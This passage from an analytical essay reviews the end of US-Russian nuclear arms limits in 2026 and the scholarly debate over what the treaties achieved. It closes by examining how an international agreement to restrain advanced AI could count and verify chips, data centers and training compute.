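Russian officials complained through the summer and autumn that there were no talks, but also said the time was not right for them. According to the newspaper Vedomosti, Ryabkov said in July that Washington had opted for an arms race by refusing to observe the limits voluntarily, and the Foreign Ministry said on 7 September that the conditions for a useful dialogue did not yet exist. Three weeks later Peskov said talks should have started "yesterday". In October Ryabkov said contact on arms control was limited to occasional meetings at other events, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. The American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, suggested in November that a new treaty might include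 all the nuclear powers, RIA Novosti reported, but no invitation to negotiate followed.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held a summit in Shenzhen, China. In a joint declaration, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and was not binding.

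The sentence about nuclear war dates from Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 meeting. The leaders of five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so it is a poor guide to what governments will do. The promised dialogue is new for these three leaders, but Russia lowered expectations the next day, when Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant. He also said that three-way summits might bring a detailed discussion closer.

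On 5 December, Lavrov was asked whether Russia wanted to return to expired agreements such as New START. He said that reviving them would hardly be useful, Kommersant reported, and that Russia first had to consider France's plans to extend nuclear deterrence to other European countries. He said Russia respected China's refusal to negotiate, but had no military alliance with China. The United States was allied with Britain and France, he said, so Moscow could not ignore British and French weapons.

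Washington and Moscow each want future arms control to include countries that do not want to take part, and specialists disagree about how to get around this. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, proposes a treaty between the two governments based on inspections and data, with high ceilings or none, so that the United States could still respond to China. The Federation of American Scientists expects no government to admit inspectors soon, and suggests limits on launchers and bombers that satellites could check. Albertson's treaty would reveal more about warheads, but it depends on the kind of access that Russia withdrew in 2023.

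### Which explanation fits the sequence?

Russian officials have long blamed the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and it does help to explain the weapons that Putin presented in 2018 as an answer to American missile defenses. An ICBM carries the Avangard glider aloft and releases it to maneuver toward its target. Burevestnik, a cruise missile, and Poseidon, a torpedo, run on nuclear power, which gives them very long range. Russia announced tests of both in October 2025. The day after the Poseidon announcement, Trump ordered the American military to resume testing nuclear weapons, though neither Russian test had involved a nuclear explosion.

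These weapons do little to explain why New START ended. Avangard counted under the treaty because it is launched on an ICBM. Burevestnik and Poseidon did not count, but a few of them would add little to the 1,550 warheads Russia could already deploy. They mattered more because they gave Washington a reason to want a broader treaty.

Missile defense became a larger issue in 2025, when Trump announced Golden Dome, a system meant to protect the whole United States against Russian and Chinese attacks as well as smaller ones. It would rely heavily on interceptors in orbit, and early cost estimates exceed half a trillion dollars. The existing defense has 44 ground-based interceptors, which could stop about 15 warheads if three were fired at each. Golden Dome would revive both McNamara's argument about defenses and the dispute that caused the Reykjavik summit to fail. Yet Russia signed New START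 eight years after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty and extended it in 2021, and Putin made his 2025 offer after Trump had announced Golden Dome. He asked the United States to avoid steps that would upset the balance, so the new system might have ended the arrangement later.

Russia's 9M729 missile was the direct cause of the American exit from the INF Treaty, but Washington had known about the tests for a decade by then. In 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis said that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", and that December the administration reaffirmed its support for the treaty. Ten months later Trump announced that the United States would leave. Russia had deployed more of the missiles in the meantime, but it had been violating the treaty throughout. Washington's aims had changed more, partly because of China. Just Security's *The End of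 Treaty Nostalgia* argues that a treaty that left China free to build such missiles was unlikely to last.

The war in Ukraine explains Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 well, since Putin named American support for Ukraine as his reason. Russia's invasion also led the United States to break off the strategic stability talks that Biden had begun. But Russia offered to keep the treaty's limits while it was still fighting, so the war explains the loss of data and negotiations better than it explains the loss of the limits. It cannot explain the end of the INF Treaty or the failed talks of 2020, which came before the invasion.

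The growth of China's arsenal is the reason American officials gave most often. CISAC puts that arsenal at 250 warheads in 2015 and 600 now, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. To reach 1,000 by then from 600 at the end of 2024, China would have to add about 65 a year, compared with an average of about 40 a year since 2015. The United States has 3,700 warheads and Russia 4,300, not counting retired ones. American planners worry that limits set with only Russia in mind might be too low to deter two large nuclear powers at once. Beijing answers that the countries with far more warheads should cut first.

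This explains why Washington did not want another long treaty like New START. It is a weaker reason for ignoring Putin's offer, which would have lasted only a year. Many of the possible additions to American forces would take that long to prepare, and Trump had said in January 2026 that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". But accepting might have made it politically harder to exceed the limits in 2027, and some of the treaty's critics wanted to start exceeding them at once.

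American politics had moved in the same direction before Trump returned. In 2023 Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee called Biden's extension of New START "naive", and a bipartisan commission recommended several ways to expand the arsenal. Pranay Vaddi, a Biden official, said in 2024 that the United States might need more deployed weapons in the coming years. A Democratic president would have struggled to find 67 votes in the Senate for a successor treaty. But Trump could have accepted Putin's offer without a vote, just as Biden had extended the treaty without one. Trump's choice was therefore the most immediate cause of the limits' end, though it would have mattered much less if the two governments had used the previous fifteen years to negotiate a replacement. Russia shares the blame for that failure, since it refused Obama's proposal, made soon after New START took effect,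 to negotiate limits on all nuclear warheads.

### How much of a break was 2026?

Treaties capped the two countries' offensive strategic forces for about 35 of the 53 years from October 1972 to February 2026. The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, SALT II never took effect, and START I entered into force only in December 1994. There was another gap of 14 months between START I and New START, when the Moscow Treaty was in force but its limit did not yet apply. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that the end of New START left strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. Just Security calls this kind of claim inaccurate, which is correct for offensive weapons.

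Just Security concludes that arms control follows political relations and cannot override them. The INF Treaty and START I fit this conclusion, since they owe a great deal to Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War. The 1972 agreements fit it less well, because Nixon and Brezhnev signed them while the United States was bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

The earlier gaps also differed from the present one. From 1977 to 1994 the ABM Treaty still limited defenses, and for much of that time both governments observed most of the SALT ceilings without being legally bound to. They were also usually negotiating, though not in 1984, and when the 2009–2011 gap began they were close to finishing New START.

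## Whether the treaties reduced danger or recorded existing plans

How much the end of New START matters depends on what that treaty and its predecessors achieved. Supporters credit the treaties with cutting arsenals, saving money, making war less likely and reducing each government's uncertainty about the other. A treaty could do any of these without the rest, so each claim needs its own evidence. Judging whether a treaty cut an arsenal requires an estimate of what the government would have built without it, and the best guides are that government's own plans and its rival's forecasts. Any estimate of savings must subtract what presidents spent to win approval at home. The errors in intelligence estimates show how uncertain each government was about the other. The effect on the chance of war is the hardest to measure because the two sides never went to war with each other.

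### Ceilings beside plans

The table compares each ceiling with the forces the two sides had around the time of signing and those they already expected to have.

| Agreement | Ceiling | Forces around signing | Existing plans or trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers: US 1,710; USSR about 2,360 | US 1,710; USSR about 2,260–2,300, with those under construction | US planned no more for five years; USSR was still building submarines |
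| SALT II, 1979 | 2,250 launchers and bombers | US 2,283; USSR 2,504 | Soviet plans from about 1970 nearly filled the limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 counted warheads | US about 10,600; USSR about 10,300 | Both forces had grown since 1980 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700–2,200 warheads | Each below 6,000 by START I's rules | Bush had announced the same range; analysts expected Russia to fall to 1,600–2,100 |
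| New START, 2010 | 1,550 counted warheads | US 1,800; Russia 1,537 (February 2011) | The planned American force would have counted as about 1,583 |

The Moscow Treaty recorded existing plans, and New START's warhead limit came close to doing so, since Russia was already 13 warheads below it when the treaty took effect. START I is the exception because its ceiling was far below what either side had.

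A treaty limit that matches a country's existing plans can still matter, because those plans may change. For three years in the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union kept two fewer MIRVed ICBMs than SALT II allowed, and in 1985 Reagan retired a submarine to stay within another of the treaty's limits. Negotiations could also influence the plans, since planners knew for years roughly which numbers were under discussion.

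### One treaty that changed a program and one that mostly did not

The INF Treaty is the clearest case of a treaty changing what both sides did. In 1987 the United States was still working toward the 572 missiles it had planned for Europe, and many of the Soviet missiles were new. Both sides then destroyed all their missiles covered by the treaty. After the treaty ended in 2019, the US Army built a new ground launcher for missiles of the banned range. Russia had already violated the treaty to get such a missile, which it would have had no reason to do if the treaty had not restricted its plans.

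The Interim Agreement changed much less. The United States went on fitting MIRVs to the missiles it already had. Cameron notes that the Nixon administration also kept developing the MX missile, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber, partly to win over conservatives and the Pentagon.

The best argument that the agreement restrained anyone is that the Soviet Union had been building silos quickly before the freeze. It went from about 900 ICBM launchers in 1968 to about 1,618 in 1972, counting those still under construction, or roughly 180 more a year. At that rate it would have added another 900 during the five-year freeze. But it had less need of new silos by then, because replacing a single-warhead SS-11 with a six-warhead SS-19 added five warheads without requiring a new silo.

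Comparing a forecast of Soviet warheads with the actual number also gives no sign that the agreement's freeze held warheads down. In 1970 Ronald Spiers of the State Department expected the Soviet Union to have up to 4,600 warheads by the end of the decade if there were no limits. It had about 6,000 in 1980, though his forecast may have been too low.

The ABM Treaty falls between these two cases. It cut the American plan from 12 Safeguard sites to two, then one, but Congress had been unlikely to pay for all 12. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the Pentagon later proposed putting short-range interceptors beside every ICBM silo, which would have required thousands of interceptors and hundreds of radars. The treaty prohibited this, but Congress might have refused to fund it anyway, since it soon shut down the only American site. The treaty's effect was clearer in 2001, when the Bush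 administration had to give notice of withdrawal before it could put even five interceptors in Alaska for use in an emergency.

### The warhead totals

The figures below are rounded counts of strategic warheads. The 1990 figures follow START I's counting rules, which undercounted bombers' weapons. The Soviet and Russian figures for the other years are outside estimates.

| Strategic warheads | 1972 | 1980 | 1990 | 2010 |
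|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,700 | 9,000 | 10,600 | 2,000 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 2,500 | 6,000 | 10,300 | 2,600 |
| Total | 8,200 | 15,000 | 20,900 | 4,600 |

The total rose two and a half times in the 18 years after the first SALT agreements, then fell by nearly four-fifths in the next 20. The two governments were negotiating or observing limits for most of both periods, so arms control by itself cannot explain either trend. The type of limit partly explains the difference. An essay in Time points out that SALT II counted delivery vehicles just as better accuracy and additional warheads were making such counts less meaningful. START I limited warheads. But the Cold War also ended around 1990, and the American stockpile had fallen steeply before START I took effect.

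There is less evidence that the treaties saved money. The ABM Treaty probably did, if Congress would otherwise have paid for more sites. Winning approval for limits on offensive weapons tended to cost money, as it did under Nixon, Carter and Obama. Cameron writes that Nixon wanted as many programs as possible under way before the talks so that he would have something to bargain with.

### Schelling's complaint

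Thomas Schelling, whose theory had inspired much of the arms control effort, was unhappy with it by the winter of 1985. Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013) quotes his complaint that it often seemed to be "the arms negotiations that are driving the arms race". He called the ABM Treaty both the high point and the end point of successful arms control. He thought negotiators had since argued about how many weapons each side had and neglected what kind they were. He wanted each side to have forces that could survive an attack but could not destroy the other side's forces.

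Schelling said that nobody had given a convincing reason, apart from saving money, to prefer smaller numbers of weapons. A first-strike calculation supports his view. In the earlier example, each side had 100 ten-warhead missiles, and the attacker used 20 of them to attack all of the other side's. If both sides cut their forces to 50 such missiles, the attacker uses ten. It uses a fifth of its force in both cases, so halving the totals does not make a first strike less tempting.

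Michael Krepon, writing in Arms Control Wonk, agrees that weapons able to destroy the other side's forces are the greater problem, but thinks numbers still matter because other countries judge the nuclear powers partly by whether their arsenals are shrinking, and that affects support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is a reasonable defense of reductions, but it gives them a different purpose from Schelling's.

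His criticism fits SALT better than the later treaties. START I required the Soviet Union to give up half of its SS-18s, the missiles that most worried American planners. START II would have addressed his complaint more fully by banning MIRVed ICBMs, but it never took effect.

### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control could not succeed. According to LibraryCat's summary, his book *House of Cards* (1992) describes a paradox in which the more motivated countries are to fight one another, the less interest they have in significant limits. Bauer's shorter version is that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible.

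Gray's argument still has followers. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that Americans wrongly assume their opponents share their goals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) praises Gray in a review of a newer book, which it credits with showing that a century of agreements has repeatedly put the United States at a disadvantage. That charge is hard to reconcile with the claim that enemies sign only unimportant agreements, which can't do much harm unless they persuade the United States to neglect its own forces. Paul Nitze feared such neglect, but presidents more often had to promise new weapons to get treaties approved.

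Gray's paradox describes 1972 and 2002 fairly well. Nixon and Brezhnev were rivals and did not limit most of what they wanted to build, while Bush and Putin were on good terms and signed a treaty that required little of either. But the paradox is hard to test, because any agreement that enemies sign can be dismissed as unimportant. The INF Treaty is the most difficult case for Gray because it made both sides destroy missiles they valued while Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan. He could answer that Gorbachev had already decided to end the rivalry, but few people in Washington were sure of that in 1987.

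### Did Washington use the talks to compete?

Green thinks SALT achieved so little because American leaders intended it to. Presidents struggled to get money from Congress for larger forces, so it made sense to cap the number of weapons, which the Soviet Union could build faster, and to keep competing on technology. Apart from the ABM Treaty, he sees little in SALT beyond high ceilings.

The MIRV decision fits this account, and so does Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's remark to his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made verification harder. Fiona Cunningham quotes the remark from Green's book in Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable XXIII-11*.

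Green argues more broadly that this competition made sense, disagreeing with proponents of the theory of the nuclear revolution, who think it was pointless. He thinks the ability to retaliate was less secure than they suppose, and that even the prospect of losing it could make a rival more cautious, force it to spend money protecting its weapons, and reassure American allies.

Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, calls Green's version of the theory a straw man. He argues that its proponents said nuclear competition ought to fade and never predicted that it would. He also finds no benefit from the competition, arguing that the nuclear balance had almost no effect on the Vietnam War, the 1973 Middle East war or the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for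 concessions, and Perkovich thinks the alert had no effect on Soviet leaders. He credits the ABM Treaty and the later limits with helping to avoid a more wasteful arms race.

The political scientist Scott Sagan had already raised the first objection in *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of reviews introduced by Mahnken. Green replied that advice about what is rational still implies a prediction. If leaders ignore the only rational policy, something irrational must be driving them, and he found little sign of that in the documents. He would presumably answer the second objection by saying that he claims mainly peacetime benefits, so his argument does not depend on Washington having won particular crises. That answer is consistent, but peacetime benefits are very hard to observe, and the best evidence for them is that American officials believed in them.

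Charles Glaser, one of the theorists Green criticizes, makes more detailed objections in the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues:

- American forces were secure as a group even when one part was vulnerable, because an attack timed to destroy the bombers would give warning to the missile crews, and the reverse.
- Leaders in Green's documents often say they want weapons that can hit Soviet missiles, but rarely ask how many Soviet weapons would survive. Without that number they could not know whether the new weapons would protect American cities.
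- Green underrates the military. Gerard Smith, the chief SALT I negotiator, thought both governments avoided a MIRV ban partly because they needed their generals' support for the talks.

Glaser concedes that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable than outside experts knew, so Moscow had some reason to worry about its future ability to retaliate.

Green replies that the two of them largely agree about how secure American forces were. He says that busy officials don't work through every calculation, that many of the best assessments remain secret, and that Congress would have stopped any president whose plan to disarm the Soviet Union leaked. He cites a 1976 State Department assessment that, with the MX, an American first strike in the mid-1980s could destroy nearly 90 percent of Soviet strategic warheads. He considers Smith's explanation about the generals unsupported. In the documents, officials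 worried instead that once they suspended MIRV tests, Congress would never let them resume, even if the Soviets cheated. Carter later refused to promise the Joint Chiefs anything in return for their support of SALT II.

Green has stronger evidence about the military's role, since civilian leaders chose these weapons, but Glaser has the stronger argument about what the weapons could achieve. If the MX had worked as well as that assessment assumed, a tenth of the Soviet force would have survived, or about 1,000 warheads in 1990. Secret papers might show that presidents expected better results, but they can't be used as evidence for either view until someone can read them.

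Leaders and generals may not have been the only ones pushing for new weapons. Miller and Arbatov, in *Mad Momentum Redux?*, recall McNamara's 1967 warning that once a new nuclear weapon works, pressure to deploy it comes from many directions. Perkovich repeats a joke by a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who told Russian scientists that his real enemy in the Cold War had been the rival American laboratory at Livermore. The Russians said it had been the same for them.

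Green is close to Schelling on one practical point. He advises officials who want to avoid an arms race to worry less about the size of forces and more about technology that threatens the other side's weapons.

### Purposes other than stability

Cameron and Maurer doubt that stability is the right test. Cameron describes other purposes, and one of them, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, can be checked against the record. In his account, even improvements to American missiles served this purpose, by reassuring allies who might otherwise have built their own nuclear weapons. McNamara once named eight countries that might soon acquire nuclear weapons, and four of them (West Germany, Japan, Australia and Sweden) never did.

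This is evidence of success, but SALT probably deserves little of the credit. The test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and American promises to defend allies influenced those countries' choices more directly. Cameron's argument is more convincing as an explanation of why the United States kept building weapons while it negotiated.

Maurer's account helps explain why the ABM Treaty lasted. The treaty suited both Smith, who wanted stability, and Laird, who wanted time. By the 1980s, advocates of disarmament also supported it because they thought limits on defenses would allow deep cuts in missiles. Whether the treaty succeeded therefore depends on which group's aims it is judged by. Laird's side got the pause it wanted but never the large defense it expected to build afterwards.

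### Knowing what the other side had

Defenders of the treaties emphasize predictability, inspections and regular contact more than the ceilings. The record supports them on the weapons the treaties covered. Before the treaties, even the high end of McNamara's 1966 forecast for Soviet ICBM launchers was about 200 too low. Under START I and New START, the two sides exchanged lists of their weapons and let each other check them. After inspections stopped, the United States could no longer tell whether Russia was slightly over the warhead limit.

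The errors stayed large where no treaty required disclosure, as Podvig found for the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Inspections did not prevent Russia from secretly developing the banned 9M729 missile.

Green and the defenders disagree most sharply about uncertainty. The defenders value treaties because a government that knows what weapons its rival has need not plan for the worst. Green argues that the United States gained by making the Soviet Union less sure that its forces would survive. If Green is right about what American leaders wanted, they had a reason to resist the openness that makes arms control useful.

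### The chance of war

The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the treaties reduced danger. Suppose the annual chance of war was 1 percent without limits on offensive weapons, and that treaties imposing such limits, if they worked, halved it. Over the 35 years when such treaties were in force, the chance of avoiding war would be about 84 percent if they worked and 70 percent if they did nothing. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that they worked should raise that estimate only to about 54 percent. Green also notes that the long peace fits explanations unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as the division of power between two large states.

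Sagan suggests studying crises, false alarms and near misses instead, to see whether weapons aimed at the other side's forces made a mistaken attack more likely. By that standard SALT did little, since it left MIRVs and accuracy largely unrestricted, and START I did somewhat more. But Sagan also shows that a weapon's effect can be hard to judge. When the United States got better at finding Soviet submarines, Moscow moved many of them closer to home, which gave American bombers more warning of an attack. An unrestricted program that threatened the Soviet ability to retaliate may thus have made one kind of surprise attack less likely. Green replies that some Soviet submarines never stopped patrolling near the American coast.

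Treaties and better relations usually came together. Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I as part of a wider easing of tension, and the INF Treaty and START I came as Gorbachev was ending the Cold War. Better relations could have produced both the treaties and the restraint. The treaties could also have improved relations by giving officials a reason to keep meeting. Comparing years with and without a treaty can't separate these effects.

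The most useful cases are those in which relations were good but treaties required little, or relations were bad but agreed ceilings remained. In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of tactical weapons without a treaty, and both countries' strategic forces shrank after 2002 under a treaty that barely constrained them. When relations were bad in the early 1980s, both governments still observed most of the SALT ceilings, and they seem largely to have kept to New START's ceilings after Russia suspended the treaty in 2023. These few cases suggest that ceilings did more to hold forces steady when relations were bad than to reduce them when relations were good. But the Soviet missile force of the mid-1980s was close to its planned size and might have stopped growing without a ceiling.

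## What an agreement between AI powers could count and check

SALT limited launchers because satellites could count silos, although the warheads did the damage. An agreement between the United States and China to restrain advanced AI would need its own unit to count. A developer trains an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations, known as training compute, on thousands of specialized chips in a data center. This produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training one of the most capable models may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards.

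### Candidates for the launcher

An agreement between AI powers would ideally count something that a rival could see from outside and that the civilian economy did not depend on. Limiting it should also limit the danger, but no candidate meets all three conditions.

| Unit | Visible from outside? | Separate from civilian use? | Tied to the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | New ones, at the factory; those already sold, only partly | No | Loosely |
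| Data centers | Large ones | No | Loosely |
| Electricity | Large loads | No | Weakly |
| Training compute | No | Partly, since few civilian projects need the largest runs | Fairly well, but less each year |
| Model capabilities | No | No | Closely, if the tests are good |
| Uses | Only their effects | Often | Closely, but often too late |

AI chips are the closest equivalent to a missile launcher. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm makes the essential chip-printing machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that having so few suppliers makes it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified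 the buildings that house only 15 percent. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could do better.

Analysts can use satellite images to reliably spot data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but they may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip. Analysts cannot tell from a photograph or an electricity bill whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

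Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are pessimistic about limiting military AI. They compared 24 weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and economies rely on them. Long-range missiles are easy to distinguish and have few other uses, which helped arms control. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be hard to distinguish and in use everywhere, and attempts at agreement on technologies with both traits have almost always failed. They suggest limiting behavior instead, but acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

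Their argument is weaker against a limit on very large training runs, which would apply to both civilian and military projects. The INF Treaty avoided a similar problem by banning conventional missiles along with nuclear ones. A limit on training runs would mean giving up some civilian benefits.

### When inspection helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom agree to limits that would save both of them money. Fear of cheating is an incomplete answer, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere. In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other watches it. Leaving aside the lower value people place on future gains, the first state complies if

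[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the agreement saves the two sides together, which is the most that a cheater can lose. *G* is what the cheater would gain from the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of the program. The faster a secret program could succeed and the more the cheater would gain from it, the higher τ must be.

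Inspections raise τ. If they revealed only cheating, enough inspection would always deter it, however strong the temptation. But inspectors also learn things that would help their government attack or win an arms race. Beyond a certain point, that government would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the least openness that deters cheating is no more than the most openness that is safe, so two states can both want a deal and still fail to get one.

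Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not limit aircraft or armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defenses were. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed searches of Saddam Hussein's palaces, which could have hidden weapons but were also where he lived. SALT I needed no inspectors because satellites alone had raised τ enough. But the theory does not explain the failure to ban MIRV tests, since that ban would not have needed inspectors either.

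Inspecting a data center could reveal far more than inspecting a silo. A New START inspector could count warheads but could not leave with a missile, whereas an inspector who copied a secret AI model's weights would have the model itself. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so they would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Training code would help a rival catch up, and plans of the power and cooling systems would help a saboteur. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that some strategists already propose threatening such sabotage to deter a bid for AI dominance.

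Inspectors would learn little by counting chips, but they could learn almost everything by reading the code those chips run. Coe and Vaynman's theory also implies that inspections are less likely to expose secrets at sites owned by civilian firms in a country with a free press, as most large American data centers are. It implies a much greater risk at military sites, which Barnett warns governments may refuse to open.

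### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, try to design checks that keep such secrets safe. They consider only activities that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work is what its owner says it is, that the models involved meet the rules, that known data centers are doing nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centers. A cheater would target the weakest of these checks. The proposal has six layers, each covering all four checks.

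| Layer | What it would record | What exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A protected log of each chip's work | Simple versions are common | A supplier could build in a secret flaw |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Suitable taps and analysis still need development | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar signals, to compare with declared work | Sensors and methods still need development | Fake code and data might pass the comparison |
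| Whistleblower programs | What employees know | Could start soon | The staff involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in employees' accounts | Could start soon | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Findings of spies, hackers and listening posts | In use | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent". If each of the last three layers independently had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 88 percent. But a government could evade all three at once by staffing a secret program with a few trusted people. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress.

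The sensors depend on compute accounting. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner can prove that 95 percent went to permitted work, the other 360,000 are unexplained, enough to run 500 chips all month. That is small for one site, but 100 such sites would have enough unexplained hours to run 50,000 chips. A cheater would still have to make those chips work together across long distances.

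*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon various verification methods could be ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but most of the other methods need years of research. One of the quicker ones is a secure processor beside each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

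They also suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and slow connections outside it. The chips could still run models for users but could not be used together efficiently for a large training run. This comes closest to the INF approach, since it restricts a physical property and requires no access to code. A state might evade it by finding ways to train over slower connections, or by spreading a run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

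Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. That is true technically, but Coe and Vaynman expect governments to refuse more access. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to avoid another obstacle, the need for a processor that both sides trust. Its method records a cluster's traffic as raw evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors would still have to check that evidence against the rules.

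None of this helps with undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that most of the effort had gone into monitoring known sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous training runs get smaller. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one possible hiding place and notes that nobody had seriously studied whether a rival could detect it.

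### Lessons from nuclear inspection

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, including studies by Baker (2023) and Hickey (2024). Baker thought that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Hickey used the INF Treaty to examine how governments could distinguish military from civilian uses of general-purpose models.

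The INF Treaty is a weaker precedent for AI than it first looks. Its inspectors used neutron counts to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable measurement that experts on both sides would accept. Two training runs might use the same chips and power and differ only in their data.

Later work supports Baker's optimism more on measuring how much computing a country does than on establishing what the computing is for. Even on measurement, his 2025 report with Kulp and others says only that states "could eventually" verify compliance, and lists many unsolved problems. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, notes that Baker's earlier study also stressed quick detection and rules that change with the technology. Such rules are especially important for a limit on training compute.

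### How quickly a compute cap would weaken

SALT I froze launchers while MIRVs multiplied the warheads each could deliver. Better algorithms and data could do the same to a cap on training compute, because they reduce the calculations needed to reach a given capability. Suppose an agreement caps each training run at *C* calculations and efficiency doubles every *T* months. After *t* months, a legal run is worth

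*C* × 2^(*t*/*T*)

in the calculations of the day the agreement was signed. Researchers call this effective compute.

The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is that efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. That makes *T* about nine months, with a range of 4 to 20. This estimate mainly measures the cost of running models, though Tadepalli combines it with estimates for training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* covers training itself, and its best guess is tenfold growth a year, or a *T* of 3.6 months.

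| Estimate | *T* in months | Legal run after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Tenfold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, slow end | 20 | 1.5 *C* | 3.5 *C* | 8 *C* | 5.5 years |
| Tadepalli, central | 9 | 2.5 *C* | 16 *C* | 100 *C* | 2.5 years |
| Tadepalli, fast end | 4 | 7.5 *C* | 430 *C* | 24,000 *C* | 1.1 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 3.6 | 10 *C* | 1,000 *C* | 100,000 *C* | 1 year |

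If negotiators capped compute at a tenth of the level they considered dangerous, that margin would last 30 months on Tadepalli's central figure, as long as the SALT I talks took, and a year on Epoch AI's figure. By comparison, the number of Soviet strategic warheads took about six years to double after 1972.

These estimates rest on thin evidence. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and many of the trend lines are based on only a handful of models. Epoch AI's author puts the likely range at 2-fold to 50-fold a year and admits that the answer might vary from day to day. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the research institute where Barnett works, gets 16-fold or 60-fold a year from the same data, depending on how it averages the trends.

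A fixed cap would still slow development. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With efficiency growing 2.5-fold, effective compute would grow more than twelvefold a year without a cap and 2.5-fold with one.

### Where the MIRV parallel fails

Unlike with MIRVs, a cap on compute might slow the progress that erodes it, because some of the biggest improvements in algorithms deliver their full benefit only in very large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold for runs near the 2023 frontier, but perhaps only 20-fold for very small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that, with compute fixed at one small scale, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every eight.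 At 13 months, a tenfold margin would last about three and a half years. But the experiments behind these figures used far less compute than modern models, so the effect at the frontier is uncertain.

Developers also gain efficiency by training small models on the output of large ones. A cap would prevent them from building larger models for this purpose, but they could still use the ones they already had.

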